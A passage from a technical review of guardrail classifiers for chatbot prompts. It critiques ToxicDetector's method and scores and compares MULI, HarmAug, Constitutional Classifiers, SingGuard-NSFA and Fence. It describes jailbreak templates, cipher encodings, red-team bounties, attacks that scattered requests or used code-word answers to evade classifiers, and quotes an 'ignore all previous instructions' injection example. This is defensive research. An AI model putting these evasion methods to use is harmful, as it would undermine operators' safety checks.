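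The best threshold also depends on the embedding model. According to the documentation for *bge small zh v1.5*, an earlier model from the same family as BGE-M3, similarities from versions before v1.5 mostly fell between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 didn't mean that two sentences were similar. With one of those versions, a threshold of 0.5 would reject almost every candidate. The developers recommend choosing a threshold from the distribution of scores on one's own data.

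#### Was the threshold chosen on the test data?

Liu and colleagues probably chose their settings using the test data. They ran the sweep on SafetyPromptCollections, the data set behind their main results. They used half of the data for training and the rest for testing, and they don't mention a separate portion for choosing settings. When researchers pick the setting with the best test score, that score partly reflects luck, so the detector will tend to do slightly worse on new prompts.

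The effect is probably small here, because any threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 would have given an F1 within 0.03 of the best. ToxicDetector also averaged 0.96 on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that the sweep didn't use. A developer who repeats the method can avoid the problem by splitting the data into three parts and using the test part only after choosing the threshold.

### What augmentation added

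Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of the loop by comparing detectors with and without augmentation in each of the seven categories. The counts in this table are again reconstructed from the F1 scores, assuming 100 harmless prompts per category and the same numbers of toxic prompts as in their tests of Perspective API and OpenAI's tool.

| Category | F1 without | F1 with | Toxic prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
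|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information leakage | 0.9434 | 1.0000 | 50 → 50 of 50 | 6 → 0 |
| Misleading information | 0.8958 | 0.9200 | 43 → 46 of 50 | 3 → 4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.9697 | 0.9800 | 48 → 49 of 50 | 1 → 1 |
| Political lobbying | 0.9451 | 0.9451 | 43 → 43 of 46 | 2 → 2 |
| Sexual content | 0.9495 | 0.9583 | 47 → 46 of 47 | 5 → 3 |
| Harmful speech | 0.8913 | 0.9167 | 41 → 44 of 50 | 1 → 2 |
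| Insult | 0.8140 | 0.9697 | 35 → 48 of 50 | 1 → 1 |
| Overall | 0.9155 | 0.9557 | 307 → 326 of 343 | 19 → 13 of 700 |

The overall F1 is the average of the seven categories, and more than half of its rise comes from insults. With augmentation, the detector caught 19 more toxic prompts, 13 of them in the insults category. Without that category, the average would have risen from 0.932 to 0.953. Perhaps requests for insults vary more than the original concepts did, since they can be about a person's looks, job, family or accent. The paper doesn't examine why insults gained so much or why political lobbying gained nothing.

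For information leakage, the detector already caught every toxic prompt without augmentation, so augmentation helped only by removing six false alarms. A detector with a few broad concepts can mistake a harmless question about company data for a request to leak it. Adding narrower toxic concepts, such as "private access credentials", may help it tell the two apart.

The smaller gains from augmentation could be due to chance. ToxicDetector reads its embeddings from the chatbot it protects, and the researchers tested it with seven chatbot models. For harmful speech, its F1 with augmentation ranged from 0.918 to 0.970 across these models, a difference of 0.052, which is about twice the gain of 0.025. For insults, the gain of 0.156 is more than twice the range between models, so it is much more convincing.

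The comparison measures how much multiplying concepts helps, but not how much extracting them helps. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a third detector that used the original toxic prompts as its points of comparison. If that detector had also scored 0.95, there would be little reason to write concept prompts.

### The review of 680 concepts

Three of the paper's authors independently read 680 of the generated concepts, and all three judged that every one described a use that OpenAI's policies prohibited. If the 680 were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the generated concepts fail this test. If so, harmless descriptions like the opening hours in the invented example are very rare, at least at the threshold the researchers used.

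The reviewers' unanimous approval is less impressive than it sounds. The language model was instructed to describe a type of toxic question, so most of its output was bound to sound prohibited. As far as the paper describes the exercise, the reviewers also saw no harmless descriptions, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have produced the same result.

The reviewers also checked only whether the concepts were prohibited, not whether they covered the range of known harms. A set of 680 paraphrases of "The user wants to rob a bank" would pass. None of the seven seed categories is specifically about self-harm, and the reviewers could have approved all 680 concepts even if none mentioned it. To check coverage, they would have to start from a list of known harms and look for those without a similar concept.

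### Does a disguise leave the concept unchanged?

Liu and colleagues argue that malicious users generally keep the concept of their request because they want the harmful answer. This is a reasonable claim about what users want, but the detector's only input is the text. Someone who asks how people robbed banks in the 1930s may want a plan for next week or help with a history essay, and a language model could reasonably summarise the prompt as a question about the past. Users can also spread a request over several harmless-looking messages, none of which contains the concept on its own.

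The detector also needs the embedding of a disguised prompt to stay close to the right concept, and the embeddings of harmless prompts to stay further away. A prompt written in cipher may not stay close if the model can't read the cipher well. Hard negatives are difficult to keep away from a toxic concept because they share its topic, as a question about preventing bank robberies does.

The paper's test of disguised prompts favours the assumption. The researchers inserted toxic prompts into handwritten jailbreak templates, and ToxicDetector, trained only on plain toxic prompts, still had an average F1 of 0.95. But a template leaves the original request intact and adds text around it, so it is one of the easier disguises to detect. The researchers don't report how ToxicDetector treats harmless requests inside the same templates, so it is hard to know whether the detector recognised the toxic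 request or reacted to the strange text around it.

ToxicDetector did much worse in an independent test. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) retrained it on nine collections and tested it on 5,340 prompts from five other sources, including jailbreaks and 730 harmful requests in the past tense. The detector missed 43% of the malicious prompts and flagged 40% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score was 0.679, whereas flagging every prompt would have scored 0.886.

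Of the 1,097 harmless prompts, 210 were unusually difficult because they were deliberately phrased like jailbreaks. Even if ToxicDetector flagged all 210, it must also have flagged about a quarter of the rest. Hassan and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to ToxicDetector's focus on openly toxic language, such as insults and profanity, because many of the attacks were polite. Politeness can't be the whole reason, because in the original tests ToxicDetector did best on information leakage prompts, which rarely contain offensive words.

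The retest still doesn't cleanly refute the assumption, because Hassan and colleagues don't say whether they generated new concept prompts from the nine training collections or kept the old ones. If they kept the old ones, the detector was comparing prompt injections and other unfamiliar attacks with concepts from seven categories that weren't meant to describe those attacks.

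## Building a detector from concept prompts

The chatbot must process a user's prompt to reply to it. ToxicDetector takes the vectors that the chatbot computes during this processing and combines them with the vectors that the same chatbot produces for the concept prompts. A neural network then classifies the result as toxic or benign. This happens before the chatbot writes its reply, so the operator can still block the prompt.

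### Layers and the last token

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. It then runs the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adjusts every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. Llama-2 7B, one of the chatbots Liu and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its layers produce 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for each token.

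In these models, a token's vector can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. In "How do I rob a bank?", only the question mark's vector can reflect the whole question. ToxicDetector therefore uses only the last token's vectors, taken from every layer.

*HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a later detector, also reads the last token at every layer, and its results give some support to both choices. With Llama-3.1 8B as the chatbot, the average F1 was 0.863 for the last token, 0.841 for an average over all tokens and 0.806 for the first token. Using every layer instead of the best single one added only 0.008, so the choice of token mattered more.

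### Two descriptions of the features

Liu and colleagues describe the next step in two incompatible ways. In their methods section, the detector multiplies the prompt's vector by a concept's vector entry by entry at each layer, and joins the results into one long list:

f = concat(e_u⁽¹⁾ ⊙ e_t⁽¹⁾, …, e_u⁽ᴸ⁾ ⊙ e_t⁽ᴸ⁾)

Here e_u⁽ˡ⁾ is the last-token vector of the user's prompt at layer l, e_t⁽ˡ⁾ is the matching vector of a toxic concept prompt, L is the number of layers, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

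In the introduction to the same paper, the detector adds up the products at each layer, which gives the inner product of the two vectors. It does this for every concept and keeps only the largest inner product per layer:

f = (maxₜ e_u⁽¹⁾ · e_t⁽¹⁾, …, maxₜ e_u⁽ᴸ⁾ · e_t⁽ᴸ⁾)

A toy model with two layers, three-number vectors and two concepts shows the difference.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
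| User's prompt | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 3) |
| Concept A | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Concept B | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Prompt ⊙ A | (2, 2, 0), sum 4 | (0, 1, 6), sum 7 |
| Prompt ⊙ B | (1, 2, 0), sum 3 | (0, 2, 6), sum 8 |

The formula in the methods section gives six features for concept A, (2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 6), and another six for concept B. The description in the introduction gives only two features in total, (4, 8), because it takes the first from A, the better match at layer 1, and the second from B, the better match at layer 2. For Llama-2 7B, the formula produces 131,072 numbers per concept, while the introduction's version produces 32 however many concepts there are.

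The difference affects how much the concept prompts contribute to detection. Concept A's first entry is always 2, so halving the first feature recovers the prompt's own value. A neural network can do the same by adjusting its weights. If the detector always multiplies by the same concepts, it could in principle learn an equally good rule from the prompt's vectors alone, and the concepts would add no information. If it uses the largest inner products instead, a new concept changes the features whenever it matches a prompt better than the old ones do.

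In the threshold sweep, the detector's F1 ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 depending on which concepts the filter let through. This range is easier to explain if the concepts carried real information, as they do with the largest inner products. But scaling the inputs differently can also make a network easier or harder to train, so the range doesn't prove that they did.

Unlike cosine similarity, inner products grow with the length of the vectors, so a prompt with a long vector can score highly even if that vector points in a rather different direction from the concept. Mohammad and Bayazıt gained about two points of F1 by scaling their vectors to equal length. Neither of ToxicDetector's descriptions includes this step.

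### The classifier

The features go into a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network that is separate from the chatbot and made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total to the next layer, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The last layer's output classifies the prompt as toxic or not.

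The smallest version has a single unit. Suppose its weights are 0.5 and 0.25 and its constant is −3. For the toy features (4, 8), it computes 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 − 3 = 1. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns this into a probability of 0.73 that the prompt is toxic, so the detector flags the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

Training compares these probabilities with the correct labels. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If the toy prompt is toxic, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and if it is benign, the penalty is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.

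We can check the two descriptions against the size of ToxicDetector's network, which has five layers and about 300 million parameters. With 131,072 inputs, the inner layers would need about 2,200 units each to reach that total, which is an ordinary width. With 32 inputs, they would need about 10,000 units each, which seems excessive for so few inputs. The formula, applied to one concept at a time, therefore seems more likely to be right. The network almost certainly doesn't join the products for all concepts, because the 680 concepts that the researchers reviewed would give 89 million inputs, and 300 million parameters would then allow only three units in the first layer.

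But the paper gives the same count for all seven chatbots it tests. Llama-3 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so the formula gives five times as many inputs as for Llama-2 7B, and a network of the same width would need nearly 1.5 billion parameters. If the inputs were the largest inner products instead, the count would hardly change between chatbots. So the 300 million figure doesn't settle the question.

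*GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) describes ToxicDetector's features as entry-by-entry products joined together, but only in a brief summary of earlier work, and that summary may just follow the formula. Liu and colleagues released their code, and a developer reproducing their results should follow it rather than either description.

ToxicDetector's classifier may also be far larger than necessary. Mohammad and Bayazıt reduce each prompt to seven numbers, such as how steeply a measure of harmfulness rises from layer to layer, and classify them with a network of 288 parameters. Doubling the network's width brought no improvement, and a weighted sum with 8 parameters scored less than one point of F1 lower. Their detector also stores one vector per layer, but even with those vectors included, at Llama-2's dimensions it would be more than 2,000 times smaller than ToxicDetector's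 classifier.

ToxicDetector's classifier was trained on half of the 2,750 prompts, or 1,375, so it had more than 200,000 parameters for every training prompt. A network that large could memorise the whole training set without learning what makes a prompt toxic.

### The reported scores

To their 1,750 toxic prompts, Liu and colleagues added 1,000 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and they trained on half of the total. The seven chatbots were two sizes each of Llama-3, Llama-2 and Vicuna, plus Gemma-2 9B. These are averages over all seven:

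| Test | Accuracy | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, seven categories | 97.58% | 1.9% | 0.964 |
| The same, in jailbreak templates | Not reported | Not reported | 0.952 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 96.39% | 2.0% | 0.963 |
| The same, in jailbreak templates | Not reported | Not reported | 0.964 |

Results varied somewhat between chatbots. On the plain prompts, the false positive rate was 1.1% with Llama-2 13B and 3.7% with Llama-2 7B, so an operator can't assume the average rate applies to a different model.

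Liu and colleagues also built a detector that uses only the last layer, based on a theoretical paper about how different models come to represent concepts in similar ways. It did worse, with an F1 of 0.899 and a false positive rate of 9.5%. It is a useful comparison, though not really an established competing method.

ToxicDetector took 0.078 seconds per prompt, against 2.2 to 2.6 seconds for three of the other methods, including OpenAI's moderation tool. Some of an online service's delay is network time, so the fairer comparison is with BD-LLM, a small separate classifier that took 0.081 seconds. ToxicDetector's main efficiency advantage is that the chatbot has already done most of the computation, so the operator doesn't have to run a second language model. Training is also quick, at 89 seconds for 100 passes through the data.

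### How far to trust them

The toxic prompts came from research benchmarks, which tend to contain short, direct requests, and the benign ones came from people's everyday chats. A network with 300 million parameters can easily learn to tell benchmark sentences from chat messages, and it would then score well without recognising harm. Splitting the data in half doesn't expose this, because both halves contain the same difference in style. A fairer test would include many hard negatives written in the same style as the toxic prompts.

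The concept prompts may also have helped the detector on the test. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they extracted concepts only from the training half. If they also used the test half, some concepts describe prompts that the detector later had to recognise.

With Llama-2 7B, the false positive rate was 0% for illegal activities and 10% for insults. A single classifier tested on one set of harmless prompts would have only one false positive rate, so the researchers either used different harmless prompts for each category or trained a separate classifier for each. If they trained separate classifiers, an operator would have to run all seven, and a harmless prompt would get through only if none flagged it. At the reported average rates, the seven together would flag about 12% of harmless prompts if their errors were independent.

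#### RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts is meant to test whether the detector works on unfamiliar data, but its entries are text openings for a language model to continue, and few of them ask for anything. The categories used here are identity attacks, offence, flirtation, profanity, sexually explicit language and threats. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that the detector recognises offensive language.

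Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the classifier for this data set. They present the test as a measure of generalisation and blame another detector's lower score on its failure to generalise, which implies that they didn't retrain. But they also say that half the data went to training, without limiting this to the first collection. They sampled 10,000 entries for the evaluation, while their accuracy figures for all seven chatbots fit a test of only 1,200, so there were plenty left to train on. The 96.39% result would be impressive for a detector trained on requests alone, but if they retrained it, the result shows only that the method can learn a second kind of data.

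#### Jailbreak templates

The templates came from published research and left each toxic prompt intact, so the scores don't show how the detector handles new or subtler disguises. With Llama-2 7B, the detector's F1 on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 0.923 to 0.975 when the texts were inside templates, even though a disguise shouldn't make toxic text easier to recognise. One possible explanation is that only the toxic texts were in templates, so the detector could use the template to identify them. But the effect wasn't consistent, since F1 fell from 0.978 to 0.958 with Llama-2 13B.

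### Later tests

Independent results are much worse. Hassan and colleagues retested ToxicDetector and found that it missed 43% of malicious prompts and flagged 40% of harmless ones, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.587. Balanced accuracy averages the share of malicious prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts let through, so guessing gives 0.5. ShieldGemma, a guardrail model from Google, scored 0.751. Hassan and colleagues' own detector, BAGEL, scored 0.675 with 430 million parameters.

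Hassan and colleagues were promoting a competing detector, and their figures for ToxicDetector seem to have changed over time. Wizwand's *Malicious Prompt Detection on Combined All Datasets (test)* (2026), a page on a benchmark-results site, lists another comparison with BAGEL, apparently from an earlier version of the same study. In that comparison, ToxicDetector missed only 4.5% of malicious prompts and flagged 32.6% of harmless ones. The two sets of figures differ greatly in how many attacks it misses, perhaps because the test prompts were different, but both give a false positive rate more than fifteen times the original 1.9%.

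Related detectors have the same problem with false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals, though not ToxicDetector. The simplest was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's vector. With Llama-2, they set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection, but it flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts from ToxicChat's real users. ToxicDetector was at least trained on real users' chats, but they came from only one collection.

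Some of these detectors compare inputs with reference prompts, much as ToxicDetector uses concept prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also changed these reference prompts, which affected the kinds of jailbreak the detectors caught. Better coverage of one kind could mean worse coverage of others, so a developer who adds concepts about fraud should check that the detector still catches requests about weapons.

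### MULI: detection from the first response token

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents MULI, a detector that needs no concept prompts. It instead uses a chatbot's tendency, learned in safety training, to refuse toxic prompts.

Before a chatbot replies to a prompt, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, as a possible first token of the reply. Hu and colleagues noticed that "Sorry" and "Cannot" tend to get higher logits after toxic prompts, even when the chatbot goes on to answer. They had first tried generating 100 replies to each prompt and counting the refusals, but this was far too slow for live use. On a balanced sample of 200 prompts, the logit for "Sorry" alone was about as accurate as counting refusals, at 81%.

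MULI uses the whole vocabulary. It converts each token's probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and rescales them so that every token has the same average and spread over the training data. It then adds them up with learned weights:

score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is the rescaled log-odds of token i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Training penalises large weights, which pushes most of them close to zero.

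The logarithm is essential. Suppose a disguised request raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1% to 3%. The chatbot will still nearly always begin with some other word, but the log-odds rise sharply, from −6.9 to −3.5. When Hu and colleagues used plain probabilities instead, the share of toxic prompts caught at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 81.2% to 1.1%.

They tested MULI on ToxicChat, with Llama-2 7B as the chatbot.

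| False positive rate | Toxic prompts caught by MULI | By Llama Guard, a guardrail model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 81.2% | 49.7% |
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 5.3% |

MULI also needs little training data. Trained on nine benign prompts and one toxic prompt, it caught 60.8% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, more than Llama Guard did. This is plausible because developers have already trained the chatbot to refuse toxic prompts, so MULI only has to learn how that tendency to refuse shows up in the logits.

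MULI's detection rate still depends on which data set it was trained on. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a second collection of real users' prompts, it caught 66.9% of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1% when trained on that collection, but only 31.3% when trained on ToxicChat. That is a loss of more than half, though Hu and colleagues call the losses between data sets slight.

The missed prompts in ToxicChat include a request for "Walter whites recipe", which refers to a drug maker in a television series, and a very long text with one harmful detail. "Tell me something risque" was among the harmless prompts with the highest scores.

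### What each detector requires

Neither paper tests the other's detector, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable. ToxicDetector's results are consistent with a test that used 100 harmless prompts per category, which is too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. An operator can still compare what the two methods require.

| | ToxicDetector | MULI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the chatbot | Last-token vectors at every layer | Logits for the first response token |
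| Training prompts | Toxic and harmless, with labels | Toxic and harmless, with labels |
| Concept prompts | Yes, written by another language model | None |
| Trained parameters | About 300 million | One weight per vocabulary token and a constant |
| After a change of chatbot | Recompute the concept vectors and retrain | Retrain |
| Reliance on the chatbot's refusals | Probably small | Heavy |

Both methods suit companies that run their own models. Developers who access a chatbot through an online service that returns only text can't use either.

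MULI's reliance on refusals limits the choice of chatbot. Hu and colleagues found that it worked best with chatbots that were hard to jailbreak. Compressing Llama-2 7B to save memory, which many operators do, lowered the share of toxic prompts MULI caught from 82.3% to 62.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Hu and colleagues expect MULI to work poorly with models that have little or no safety training, and they didn't test attacks designed to fool it. ToxicDetector may be less sensitive to the choice of chatbot, since its average F1 with the two Vicuna models was 0.964, the same as its average over all seven models.

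A jailbreak that reduces the chatbot's probability of refusing to almost zero would weaken MULI's evidence. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's middle layers still respond strongly to harmful content after a jailbreak bypasses the refusal. That is a good reason to take vectors from inside the model, as ToxicDetector does, but it doesn't show that interpreting them requires concept prompts.

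Several later detectors work without concept prompts. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) train small classifiers on the internal vectors of the chatbot that serves users. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) does something similar with labelled data from seven benchmarks, and reports better results than the guardrail models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. A developer considering ToxicDetector should first train a plain classifier on the same vectors and prompts. If the concept prompts don't improve on that classifier, widening the range of training prompts makes more sense.

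## Other ways to generate training prompts, and how to choose

Developers can also widen the range of training prompts without using concept prompts. A language model can write new toxic prompts directly, either from a few examples or from written rules about what users may and may not ask for. Developers can also generate prompts with dozens of models, so that no single model's patterns dominate the data, or train a generator to write prompts that the current detector gets wrong. Researchers have tested these methods with different detectors and different kinds of harm, so the scores don't show which method is best, but the experiments give a fair idea of what each one requires and where it falls short.

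### Starting from examples

Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, too many to run beside a chatbot on a phone. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) therefore used it to train DeBERTa-v3-large, a model with 435 million. In this technique, called distillation, the small model learns to reproduce both the large model's judgments and the labels in an existing data set, in this case WildGuardMix. The researchers thought the harmful requests in WildGuardMix were too similar to prepare a small model for unfamiliar ones.

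To add more prompts, the researchers repeatedly showed a generator a few prompts picked at random from the data set and asked for a new harmful one-sentence prompt that didn't copy the examples. Safety-trained models tend to refuse this request, so the researchers had to get around the refusals before the method worked. The generator, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, then wrote 100,000 prompts. Two other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the prompt alone and with each response, which gave 300,000 new training examples. Unlike ToxicDetector's augmentation loop, the generator never builds on its own output, because its examples always come from the original data.

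The results include the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises a detector's precision across all thresholds. A detector that scores every toxic prompt above every harmless one has an AUPRC of 1, while random scoring gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of prompts that are toxic.

| Test set | F1 without new prompts | F1 with | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
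| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

Before training on any generated prompts, the small model already outperformed its teacher, Llama Guard 3, which averaged an F1 of 0.708 and an AUPRC of 0.772. The generated prompts helped most on OpenAI's test set and ToxicChat. Neither was in the training data, so the gain could mean that the model generalizes better. But these are also the two test sets that contain prompts without answers, and the generated data included 100,000 such prompts, so the gain could instead come from training on the same format.

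F1 barely changed on any of the four. The small model became better at ranking prompts by harm, but at a fixed threshold it made almost the same number of mistakes, so an operator would have to choose a new threshold to benefit.

Lee and colleagues also trained the small model on prompts that a simple program had altered by swapping in synonyms and by inserting, moving and deleting words at random. This much cruder method achieved about half of the improvement in ranking, raising the model's average AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.816, but its F1 fell to 0.713. Any developer who pays for generated prompts should run this comparison too, because altering prompts this way costs almost nothing.

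To show that the generated prompts added variety, the researchers grouped the training prompts into clusters of similar texts and found 332 clusters with the generated prompts and 65 without them. Some of that increase would come from the larger number of prompts alone, because the clustering method counts a region as a cluster only if enough prompts fall close together, and adding 100,000 prompts makes more regions dense enough to count. The gains also shrank as the researchers added more generated prompts, which they think may be due to repetition.

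This route is best at supplying new subjects. It adds less variety in form, because the generator wrote single sentences and had no instructions to disguise them. The small model detected several well-known automated jailbreaks, but both it and Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC below 0.5 on prompts encoded as a simple cipher. The small model also learns what counts as harmful from Llama Guard 3's labels. If Llama Guard 3 labels prompts about some kind of fraud as harmless, for example, the small model learns to do the same.

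The smallest of the six generators tested gave the highest AUPRC, and the choice of generator changed the average F1 by less than 0.01. Running the finished detector on the WildGuardMix test set cost about 2 cents, compared with 8 cents for Llama Guard 3.

### Starting from written rules

An operator may have a clear policy but no examples of people breaking it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from this position in *Constitutional Classifiers*, their work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They wanted to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and especially to block universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every request in a field.

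Their "constitution" is two plain-language lists, one of prohibited content, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals, and one of permitted content on neighbouring subjects, such as school chemistry and common medicines. A language model without refusal training writes queries for the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

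Next, language models create more versions of the queries and answers by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the chatbot's background instructions and applying known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. In a further step, called automated red teaming, a model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks for the queries already in the data. Some of these attacks run over several messages or fill a very long prompt.

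Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on the result and ordinary harmless text. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

#### The prototype and the usable version

The published results describe two easily confused systems. One was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of real traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

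The usable version was evaluated with automated tests instead of a prize. With the classifiers, the chatbot refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts built with techniques kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The traffic sample had 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 points is about 19 of them, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points.

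The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their own jailbreak attempts as possible while keeping false alarms below set limits. But they chose only two thresholds, and the held-out set contained 5,681 attempts, so luck can't account for much of the result. More importantly, all the attempts were based on the same ten requests about chemical weapons, so the test measures how well the classifiers handle new forms of familiar content.

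Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of rewriting methods while keeping the training data at a quarter of the full set's size. Recall at a fixed false positive rate generally rose with more methods. Most experiments with generated data increase variety and volume together, so this one provides better evidence that variety itself helps. Recall also generally rose with more data and with larger classifiers.

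#### What the successor had to fix

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the original design. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a long harmless text and has the chatbot put them together. In the other, the chatbot answers in code words, so its answer looks harmless to a classifier that is not given the question.

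These disguises make the model less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another, both of which combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Since the drop varied this much, an attacker may be able to find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

More training prompts would probably not have closed this gap, since a classifier that reads only the answer can learn very little from one written in code words. The researchers instead had one classifier read the prompt and answer together. They found that their existing prompt classifier could do this without special training, so the old generated data was still useful.

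People attacking the new version found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. That is about half the rate, but two or fewer would turn up about one time in five even if the new version were no better.

Reading both sides of the conversation with a single large classifier took 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a lightweight classifier check all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe on the chatbot's own internal vectors. The whole system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier, and roughly 1/27 of that of the original pair. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and in 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got answers to all eight target questions in the detail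 an unprotected model would give.

The main advantage of this method is that a company with a different policy can rewrite the lists and generate new data. However, the training set will miss any topic that the policy's writers forget to list. If they leave out investment scams, for example, translating or paraphrasing the existing prompts won't add them.

### Many generators and paired prompts

A single language model tends to reuse the same phrases and scenarios. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used 74 openly available models to generate prompts for a guardrail at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The guardrail protects agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on a person's behalf by running code, changing files or calling other software. It looks for threats such as prompt injection, data theft and malicious code. It does not cover violence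 or drugs, so its scores don't measure how well it detects prompts about those subjects.

Li and colleagues began with definitions of 185 risks, 160 of them for prompts and 25 for answers. They generated the data in four stages:

1. Each of the 74 models reads each definition and writes pairs of examples. One member of a pair is risky and the other is a hard negative. An order to ignore all previous instructions, for instance, has as its partner a polite request to ignore the user's last question and start a new topic.
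2. The researchers pick up to one risky example per model and definition, and all the models write variations on it. They keep about 1,000 examples per risk, balanced so that no generator dominates.
3. A translation model puts every example into Chinese. It also puts half of them into one of 11 other widely used languages and the other half into one of 120 less common ones.
4. A larger model labels everything again, and the researchers discard any example whose new label differs from the old one.

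After each of the first three stages, a separate model checks the labels and a program removes near-duplicates. The final prompt set has 935,405 examples, a little over half of them harmless.

Li and colleagues' largest model had an F1 of 97.0% on their own test set, against 84.8% for the best competitor. On prompts from five outside collections, it had 91.3%, against 84.7%. The second test is more trustworthy, and the researchers acknowledge that their own test set may favour their model. But about two-thirds of the outside prompts are risky, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 80.5%.

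False positive rates make the difference between the two tests much clearer. Li and colleagues don't report them, but they can be calculated from the paper's precision, recall and prompt counts. The last row of this table is for Llama Guard 3 with small classifiers added on top. The researchers trained these classifiers on their generated data and left the underlying model unchanged.

| Detector | Own test: recall | False positive rate | Outside test: recall | False positive rate |
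|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA, 9 billion parameters | 99% | 4% | 98% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53% | 2% | 87% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 with added classifiers | 94% | 23% | 97% | 64% |

SingGuard-NSFA wrongly flagged one in 25 harmless prompts on its own test and one in three on the outside test. The outside collections are about attacks, so their harmless prompts are probably harder to classify than everyday ones, and some labels may be wrong because seven language models assigned them by vote. Even so, the model was much worse at recognising harmless prompts from the new sources, although its recall was almost unchanged.

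The added classifiers improved Llama Guard 3's F1 on both tests, which Li and colleagues present as a sign that other guardrails can benefit from the method. Most of the improvement came from flagging far more prompts. On their own test, recall rose by 42 points, but the false positive rate also rose from 2% to 23%, even though the training data included many hard negatives. An operator who cares about false alarms would want a higher threshold than the default of 0.5.

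It isn't clear how much the number of generators matters. The researchers compared data from the first stage, the second stage and both together, and the F1 scores on their own test differed by less than two points. They didn't try using one generator or five. A smaller developer could reasonably start with a few models from different companies and add more only if the new ones produce prompts unlike those already in the set.

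### Making generated prompts resemble real ones

A bank that runs its own chatbot may have many ordinary customer questions but hardly any attacks. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) worked with this kind of data at JPMorgan Chase, starting from a few hundred harmless queries from real users and a written definition of what the guardrail should stop.

One language model, the generator, writes prompts that violate the definition. A second model sees one real query and one generated prompt, guesses which is real and explains its guess. It might say that the generated prompt is too vague or too polished. A third model uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, and the cycle repeats until the changes stop helping or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. None of the models needs retraining, because only the instructions change.

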